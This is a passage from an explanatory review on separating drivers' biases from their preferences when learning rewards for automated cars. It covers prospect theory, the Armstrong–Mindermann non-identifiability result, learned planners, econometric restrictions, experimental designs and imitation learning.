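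No value of c works in the first row because the emergency never happens in the clip. Under regret, c = 100 makes the expected reward of overtaking 4 − 0.05 × 100 = −1, so overtaking was a mistake that happened to turn out well. In the third row, the emergency makes up a quarter of the worst 20% of cases, so a c of 20 gives 4 − 0.25 × 20 = −1.

The last two rows show the effect of framing. If the passenger is happy to follow the lorry, overtaking is a chance to gain time. If they expected to have passed it by now, staying behind feels like a loss, so still preferring to stay behind implies a greater fear of the emergency. Introducing the clips by saying that the passenger is late could more than double the inferred weight on safety.

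### What people believe about the car

The answer also depends on how well the passenger thinks the car can drive. If they believed the chance of an emergency was 10% instead of 5%, the regret model would give c = 50 instead of 100.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, change the regret model by replacing the best possible driving with the driving that the person expects from the car. In their study, people compared clips of self-driving cars, including an overtaking pair. Changing what people believed about the car's abilities significantly changed their preferences. A separate test is needed to show that the new formula predicts a passenger's next answer better than the old one.

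Dandekar and colleagues also argue that people should judge the clips by how well the car will be able to drive after training. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who assumes perfect driving will choose the cliff road, but a car trained on that answer may drive imperfectly and go over the edge. In their simulations, beliefs close to the car's actual ability after training usually gave the best results.

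Other recent tests of non-standard choice models on people's comparisons of driving are hard to find. Studies that collect such comparisons tend to use them for other purposes. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) had 21 people compare pairs of simplified overhead videos in seven scenarios to check whether a program's rankings looked reasonable. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests automatic scoring methods on 862 pairs that GPT-4 labelled and people checked. The researchers removed pairs with no clear preference, which is sensible for scoring but discards the close comparisons that a choice model also has to predict.

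### Are comparisons more reliable than demonstrations?

An engineer who combines comparisons with other evidence has to decide how much to trust each kind. Engineers often use the same rationality coefficient for all of them, but a person may find it much easier to compare two drives than to perform one. Ghosal and colleagues studied how much to trust demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, where the person decides when to halt the robot.

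In simulations of people who were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, learning from demonstrations was more accurate with a fitted β than with β = 1. Fitting β didn't help when the simulated people were too optimistic or pessimistic. Their best β varied more from one reward to another, so a value measured with known rewards was less useful for unknown ones. Even where fitting β helped, a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better.

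The most informative kind of evidence depended on β. The learner gained the most information from demonstrations when people were very reliable, because each demonstration was a choice among all the possible actions. Comparisons were better when people were unreliable, because an engineer can choose two options that make either answer informative, whereas an unreliable demonstrator often does something that reveals little about their preferences.

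Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people in a grid world with controls made slippery so that demonstrations would be difficult. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the algorithm could choose whether to request a demonstration or a comparison.

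This is a good reason to estimate β separately for comparisons, but it doesn't show that people judge real driving almost perfectly. The researchers told participants which reward to pursue, so nobody had to decide how much a frightening manoeuvre bothered them.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

*Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) tested whether passengers want to be driven the way they drive, using 15 students in a driving simulator. If they did, an engineer could just record them at the wheel.

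In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile route. In the second, they rode as passengers in simulated automated cars with four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They experienced each style in four situations, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning at a junction. Basu didn't tell them that one of the styles was their own, and disguised it by changing the scenery, reordering the situations and smoothing out some of the steering.

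The students rated each ride on how much they would want it for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. Basu also gave each style a defensiveness score, based on measurements such as following distance and speed when turning.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation. On average, the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the student's own. However, in each situation, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, and 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style. The defensiveness of the preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, but the correlation between the believed and actual styles was only 0.40. After riding with their own style, one student complained that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have".

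The gap between actual and perceived style is the more striking result. The evidence that people prefer a more defensive car is weaker, because the difference was significant in only two of the four situations. In one of the others, several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car and on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. The overall significance test also has 60 degrees of freedom from 15 people, so it seems to treat each person's ratings in different situations as independent. Students also had only four styles to choose from, so the one they liked best may still have been far from what they wanted.

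Even so, the study gives reason for caution about using recordings of a person's driving to set up their car. Asking people whether they want the car to drive like them would not help much either, because most would say yes while imagining a driving style that differs from their own.

A passenger's preferences may also change during a trip. Basu gives the example of someone who first wants the car to let another driver merge, then gets frustrated with that driver and wants to overtake. A model with one set of weights treats the second preference as noise. Basu's alternative learns two sets of weights from a series of connected questions, but in a study with real users, the two sets did not differ significantly for individuals.

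### Should a car correct its passenger's bias?

Suppose an engineer fits prospect theory to the overtaking answers, with staying behind as neutral, and finds that the passenger's penalty c is 25. If the car removes the bias, it uses this penalty with the true 5% chance. Overtaking is then worth 4 − 0.05 × 25 = 2.75 points more than staying behind, so the car overtakes. If the car keeps the bias, it stays behind, as the passenger usually prefers.

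The argument for removing the bias is that the passenger wants to arrive quickly and unharmed, and exaggerating a small risk makes them misjudge how to do that. Someone who learned the true odds might be glad the car had ignored their answer. Some biases also make people accept too much danger. Rahmani and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate the risk of a head-on collision and underestimate risks from the side. A car that kept the second bias might drive too close to the vehicles beside it.

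The argument for keeping it is that fear is unpleasant even when the danger is small. If the passenger's fear during those few seconds in the oncoming lane subtracts 3.75 points, overtaking is worth 4 − 1.25 − 3.75 = −1 point. Staying behind is then the better choice for this passenger, so preferring it is not a mistake that needs correcting.

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, take a similar view. Their system infers a passenger's emotional or physical condition, urgency and risk tolerance, then selects an aggressive, standard or conservative driving style. For 85% of 240 descriptions of trips by real people, it chose the style the passenger had confirmed. The system accepts the passenger's risk tolerance without checking whether it is based on a mistake.

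An engineer who removes a bias must also choose what to replace it with. Even averaging over the true probabilities reflects an attitude to risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example in which the best path for an automated car depends on the risk measure and on how much risk is acceptable.

The car could treat a passenger's mistaken beliefs differently from their fear. If the passenger changes their mind after seeing the true odds, the car can follow the corrected preference. If they still hate being in the oncoming lane, the fear still matters, and the car should avoid causing it or wait for a larger gap. The case for respecting a bias towards caution is stronger than the case for respecting one towards danger, because other people on the road share the risk.

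When an automated car predicts what other drivers will do, it has to include their bias, whether that bias is a mistake or a genuine fear. Suppose the person behind the lorry is driving their own car, with the same fitted preferences and β = 1. They will overtake 27% of the time, but an oncoming automated car that leaves out the bias will predict 94%. Passengers' comparisons may still be poor evidence for such predictions, since Basu's students often drove differently from the way they wanted to be driven.

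## Can a driver's biases be told apart from what the driver wants?

Suppose a driver is coming up behind a bus at a stop. Braking now costs 1 point in lost time. Braking late costs nothing unless the bus pulls out too suddenly for the driver to stop, which has a 1% chance of happening. If a collision costs 50 points, braking late loses only 0.5 points on average, so it is the better choice. This driver nevertheless brakes early 73% of the time. At least three explanations fit:

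- The driver dreads collisions, so one would cost them 200 points instead of 50.
- A collision would cost them 50 points, but they give the 1% chance a weight of 4%, as Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters predict.
- A collision would cost them 50 points, but the bus looks closer than it is, and from that distance the chance really would be 4%.

In each case, braking late seems to the driver to lose 2 points, 1 more than braking early, so noisy rationality with β = 1 gives a 73% chance of braking early. An engineer can ignore whether the driver dreads collisions or misjudges distances when only forecasting their braking at similar bus stops, but not when designing a car that will carry them as a passenger. The car should brake early for someone who dreads collisions, but it can brake later for someone who misjudges distances, because the car measures distances accurately.

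### Any reward can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an engineer cannot tell a driver's biases from what the driver wants using behaviour alone, even if the engineer knows exactly what the driver would do in every situation. They describe a person as a pair, a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns a reward into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair explains the behaviour π if p(R) = π.

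For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. One example is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. A car that tries to serve the driver therefore has no guarantee of doing well. Whatever the car does, some reward consistent with the driver's behaviour makes the car's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

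The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out. Any pair that explains the behaviour can also generate it, so its program can't be much shorter than one that just lists the behaviour. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because each adds only a few lines to the list:

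| Planner | Reward | The driver at the bus stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and brakes anyway |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Brakes for the sake of braking |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Hates braking and always does what they hate |

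A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the strength of each bias in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full explanation would have to give its strength for each.

Simplicity also can't tell a realistic reward from its opposite. Take a realistic pair (p, R), and let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward before planning, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel:

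−p(−R) = p(R).

A driver who wants to avoid a bus and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to hit it but plans in reverse, choosing actions that work against that goal. The second explanation is only slightly longer, since it adds one minus sign to the goal and another to the planning. Watching the driver on other roads wouldn't distinguish the two, because the second driver would plan in reverse there too.

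Parts of this argument are informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result does not hold in languages designed to defeat it. They also argue, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are longer than absurd ones.

An engineer can rule out the absurd pairs by assuming that drivers don't want to crash and that what they want affects what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that they can't be learned from observation alone, however much of it there is. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. But the two assumptions about drivers don't help the engineer choose among the three explanations for early braking, because in all three the driver wants to avoid the bus and acts accordingly.

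### Assuming the form of the bias

One approach is to decide in advance which biases a person might have, then infer the strength of those biases along with the person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which makes a reward more tempting as it gets close. The model describes each possible person by their preferences, beliefs, discount rate and the level of noise in their choices. People who discount hyperbolically are also divided into those who foresee their future temptations and those who don't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each description fits the observed person, given their actions.

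In the main example, someone walking towards a vegetarian café goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A person who wanted doughnuts all along would probably have gone to another branch that was closer, unless they didn't know it was open. The route also fits someone who preferred the café but failed to foresee the temptation. The method assigns a probability to each explanation that fits.

When a walker chose doughnuts on two occasions out of three, the method gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people, of whom 54% chose the café. They count this as agreement, but 27 people out of 50 is close to an even split. (The 95% margin of error for such a sample is about 14 points; the paper gives 7.)

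Their other experiments support the method better. When 120 people rated explanations for similar walks, they gave the highest ratings to explanations about yielding to temptation or avoiding it. In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations, and the three most common kinds were also the three the model rated highest. This shows that the method's interpretations of behaviour are much like people's, but not that either are right, because the walkers were drawings with no true preferences to check against.

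At the bus stop, the method would need a model that includes the collision penalty, the probability weight and the error in judging distance. However many times the driver approached the same bus stop, many combinations of these three values would fit the data equally well, and the choice between them would depend on the engineer's prior assumptions. Evans and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when their 59% rose after they assumed in advance that very noisy choices were less likely.

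### Learning the bias from many tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner without listing possible biases. They modelled the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns behaviour. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the engineer knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

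If the rewards are known for some tasks, the network first learns from those tasks how the person plans. The engineer then freezes the network and searches for the rewards that explain the person's behaviour in the other tasks. If no rewards are known, the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner in simulation, and the engineer then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

Shah and colleagues tested this on 12 kinds of simulated people in small grid mazes. Some were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged probabilities, and half also chose noisily. The table shows how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward. The last column shows how often each method predicted the person's actions after the researchers had moved the walls:

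| Method | Reward earned, average over all 12 | Reward earned when the person planned perfectly | Actions predicted for that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect planning | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network, assuming noisy rationality | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near-optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
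| Planner and rewards learned together, from scratch | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-perfect planning | 72% | 98% | 26% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming either standard model, but Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a neural network. Their conclusion relies on the person who planned perfectly, for whom the exact calculation reached 98%. It reached only 9% for a noisily rational person, so its average is below those of the two successful learning methods. The exact calculation is therefore a good choice only if the engineer already knows roughly how noisy the person is.

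The most important result for driving is that the method that learned everything from scratch predicted actions best, even in mazes with new walls, but recovered almost none of the reward. Prediction scores were low for all methods, partly because several actions were often equally good. The method's planner and reward were both wrong in ways that cancelled out, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued could happen. An engineer who chose a driver model by its predictions alone could likewise end up with one that is wrong about what the driver wants.

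The method also needed 8,000 examples, each listing what the person would do from every square of a maze, which is more than any driver could provide. A driver may plan differently at bus stops and on motorways, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that using one planner for many tasks is a strong assumption.

### Restrictions from econometrics

Economists have a similar problem when they infer what people or firms want from a series of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the standard economic model, dynamic discrete choice, leads to nearly the same equations as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They also explain why those equations don't have a unique solution. With 10 situations and 3 actions, a complete record of behaviour provides 20 independent numbers, but by their count the model has 321 unknowns,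 300 of which are the person's beliefs about what each action leads to.

Economists therefore add restrictions, and each would give the engineer at the bus stop something different:

| Restriction | What the engineer assumes | Use at the bus stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rational expectations | The driver's beliefs match the true frequencies | Measure the 1% and infer a penalty of 200 |
| Known reward | The driver wants only the stated payoffs | Set the penalty at 50 and infer a believed chance of 4% |
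| Anchor action | The reward for one action in each situation is known | Fix the cost of braking early at 1 point |
| Two environments | The reward stays the same while the outcomes of actions change in a way the driver understands | Compare a dry road with a wet one |
| Exclusion restriction | Something affects what the driver expects the bus to do but not what the driver wants | Compare a bus that is signalling with one that is not |

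The rational expectations assumption rules out two of the three explanations, so models that use it can't test them. The assumption that the reward is known is most plausible in games. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that they only want to win the game. For driving, this assumption is more plausible in a simulator with a points system than on a real road.

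An anchor action that looks harmless can still be wrong, and the model will then fit the recorded choices perfectly but may mispredict what happens when conditions change. An engineer can always get a perfect fit by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. At the bus stop, this gives −0.31 for braking early and −1.31 for braking late. With these rewards, the model would still predict early braking 73% of the time if the bus became ten times as likely to pull out.

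The exclusion restriction is useful when two people have to predict each other. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a method that also requires accurate estimates of a player's beliefs at two values of the excluded variable. It reports that researchers found Burger King's beliefs were biased, and that assuming unbiased beliefs made competition seem less important than it was. In the earlier merge, the lorry tailgating the motorway car could serve as the excluded variable, since it affects only the other driver's reasons to yield.

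*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies a related case, in which getting information takes attention. It shows that a researcher can infer the disutility of attention and part of a person's preferences from choices, even if the person starts with mistaken beliefs that the researcher doesn't know. However, the researcher can recover only some features of the remaining preferences without knowing those beliefs.

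### A procedure for driving data

An engineer can design the richer model to include noisy rationality as a special case, as prospect theory does. Any improvement in fit then comes from the bias terms. A model of the bus stop, for example, might have a collision penalty, a probability-weighting exponent and a distance error. It reduces to noisy rationality when the exponent is 1 and the distance error is zero.

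Before collecting data, the engineer should run a parameter recovery test, which means simulating drivers with known parameters in the planned situations and checking whether fitting recovers those parameters. The test would fail if the 1% bus stop were the only situation, because a driver with a penalty of 50 and a weight of 4% behaves there like one with a penalty of 100 and a weight of 2%, so the fit could return either. The engineer should also simulate drivers from each rival model and check that the comparison picks the right one. Passing these tests shows only that the data would be sufficient if one of the models were correct. The attention experiments on simulated drivers had the same limitation.

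As the roundabout study showed, the test data should contain whole encounters, not frames from encounters used for fitting. Holding out some encounters from each driver tests what the model has learned about those drivers, but testing whether it works for new drivers requires holding out all of a driver's encounters.

A model that fits one part of a person's record well can fail to predict the next part. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance during Automated Driving* (2025) tested its model further on seven people whom it had described with more than 80% accuracy. The model was refitted to the first half of each person's record and tested on the second half. Accuracy stayed above 80% for four people but fell to 41% and 36% for two others.

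Most drivers provide too little data for individual estimates, and pooling everyone hides their differences. A hierarchical model compromises by treating each driver's parameters as draws from a population. Suppose planning horizons average 6 seconds across drivers, with a standard deviation of 2, and one driver's own data suggest 10 seconds with a standard error of 2. The hierarchical estimate is 8 seconds. With four times as much data, the standard error falls to 1 and the estimate rises to 9.2. The hierarchical model reduces random error, but it can't separate the penalty from the probability weight for the population if they are inseparable for every driver.

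The engineer can penalise extra parameters with the Akaike information criterion, which is

AIC = 2k − 2 log L,

where k is the number of parameters and L is the probability of the data under the fitted model. A model with five extra parameters has to raise log L by more than 5 to be worthwhile. This calculation also has to use independent observations. If an engineer divides each encounter into 40 frames and treats them as independent, a real gain of 0.5 can look like a gain of 20.

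Finally, the engineer should test the model on a road layout that was not in the fitting data. This catches rewards that only restate old behaviour, like the logarithms at the bus stop. Passing the test isn't enough to establish what the driver wants, because in Shah and colleagues' mazes the method that recovered only 3% of the reward passed a similar one.

### An experiment that changes only the odds

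The explanations for early braking agree at a 1% chance but not at higher ones, so an experimenter can separate them by changing the odds and keeping the payoffs fixed. Suppose people drive up to the bus in a simulator after learning the exact chance that it will pull out. If it does, anyone who has not braked early will hit it, so judging the distance no longer matters. A collision loses 50 points, though someone who dreads collisions may treat it as a loss of 200. Braking late then has these costs in the driver's mind:

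| Explanation | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreads collisions | 2 | 20 | 100 | 180 |
| Exaggerates small probabilities | 2 | 8.5 | 23 | 39 |
| Judges by the worst 25% of cases | 2 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Misjudged the distance | 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 45 |

Three blocks of trials would separate all four drivers. If braking early costs 1 point and the chance of a collision is 1%, only the driver who misjudged the distance will usually brake late. If braking early costs 10 points and the chance is 10%, the driver who exaggerates small probabilities will usually brake late too. If braking early costs 60 points and the chance is 90%, only the driver who dreads collisions will usually brake early.

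The experimenter can also test noisy rationality without knowing any driver's penalties. If the penalty is e for braking early and c for a collision, the log-odds of braking early are β(cp − e), where p is the chance that the bus pulls out. Plotted against p, this is a straight line for any values of β, c and e. A habit of braking early moves the line up but keeps it straight. Probability weighting bends it into a curve that is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. For a driver who judges by the worst 25% of cases, the line rises until p reaches 25% and then stays level.

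Other models make different predictions. A driver will ignore the odds if the bus is beyond their planning horizon or if they didn't notice the announcement. Moving the bus closer will change the driver's behaviour in the first case, and repeating the announcement will change it in the second. In evidence-accumulation models, decisions should be slowest when the two options are about equally good. Levels of reasoning should make little difference while a computer moves the bus at random, but they could matter if participants learn that another person is driving it.

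Kwon and colleagues' traffic-light survey used only two values for the odds, too few to tell a curve from a straight line. Simulator studies are limited because a simulated crash doesn't hurt the driver. Participants may also disbelieve the announced odds, so the experimenter should ask them what they think the chance is. If the announced chance is 1%, a participant who says it is 4% has a mistaken belief, while one who says 1% but acts as if it were 4% is weighting the probability.

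### Cognitive models against machine learning

A choice model used for prediction has to be measured against programs that learn directly from recorded traffic. Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, compared how well the two approaches predict whether a driver will go in front of another car. The cognitive model, Commotions, combines noisy perception, evidence accumulation and reasoning about the other driver. They compared it with Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts paths, and with a simple logistic regression.

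The data came from left turns in a simulator, a simulated crossroads and drone recordings of German roundabouts. The researchers split each dataset at random ten times. They also made one deliberately hard split of each, whose test set contained the smallest gaps that drivers had accepted and the largest they had rejected.

Commotions predicted paths more accurately than Trajectron++ on all three datasets with random splits. At the roundabouts, its average error was 1.08 metres, compared with 1.43 for Trajectron++ and 1.33 for logistic regression. The differences were not significant on most of the other measures, which concerned whether the driver would go.

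Schumann and colleagues suggest that cognitive theory makes predictions more reliable in unusual cases. Results on the hard split support this only in comparison with logistic regression, which Commotions beat on six of the eight measures of whether the driver would go. Commotions did not significantly beat Trajectron++ on any of the split's 11 measures, and it was significantly worse on two.

The comparison of path errors is also indirect, because Commotions predicts whether and when a driver will go, and the researchers used two copies of Trajectron++ to turn those predictions into paths. They chose the best versions of Commotions from 16 candidates using the same test sets. They also limited every program to the positions and speeds of two vehicles at two moments, which removes much of a neural network's usual advantage.

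A learned model may do well on recorded data and still drive badly. In an open-loop test, it predicts a whole path from a recorded starting point. In a closed-loop test, it controls a simulated car and must deal with the results of its own errors. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) let eight fitted driver models control cars on a simulated three-lane motorway. The data-driven models crashed or left the road far more often than the rule-based ones. Judging only by eye, the researchers also found that three old car-following formulas looked more like real German motorway driving.

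Near-collisions are a particular problem for learned models because recorded traffic contains so few of them. Schumann and colleagues give this as a reason for building their active-inference model of collision avoidance. A few simulator experiments can show how people respond to such emergencies, but they produce far too little data to train a large neural network.

### When to imitate instead

The simplest way to learn from recorded driving is behaviour cloning, which has no reward function or choice model. As Rahmani and colleagues describe it, a program learns to produce the recorded action aᵢ in each recorded situation sᵢ by minimising

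L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ),

where π_θ is the program's behaviour, θ its adjustable parameters, N the number of examples, and ℓ the size of each error.

Imitating drivers' behaviour avoids the problem of separating biases from preferences. Banerjee and colleagues, who advocate modelling biases, accept that imitation works well when data are plentiful and new situations resemble the old ones. Both conditions can hold in simulations of ordinary motorway traffic, where the engineer does not need to know why drivers brake.

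The case for imitation is weaker when conditions change. Rawat and Rust point to Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that records can't show what people would do under a low tax. Economists instead estimated what car owners wanted and used this to predict the effects of a lower tax. A traffic simulator faces the same problem with an unfamiliar junction design.

Learning a reward can be worthwhile even with a lot of data. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and that its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

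Imitation is least suitable for a car that serves a passenger. A car that copied the driver at the bus stop would brake early 73% of the time, whichever explanation was true. It would usually waste the time of a passenger who had only misjudged the distance, and on about one approach in four it would brake late for a passenger who dreads collisions.
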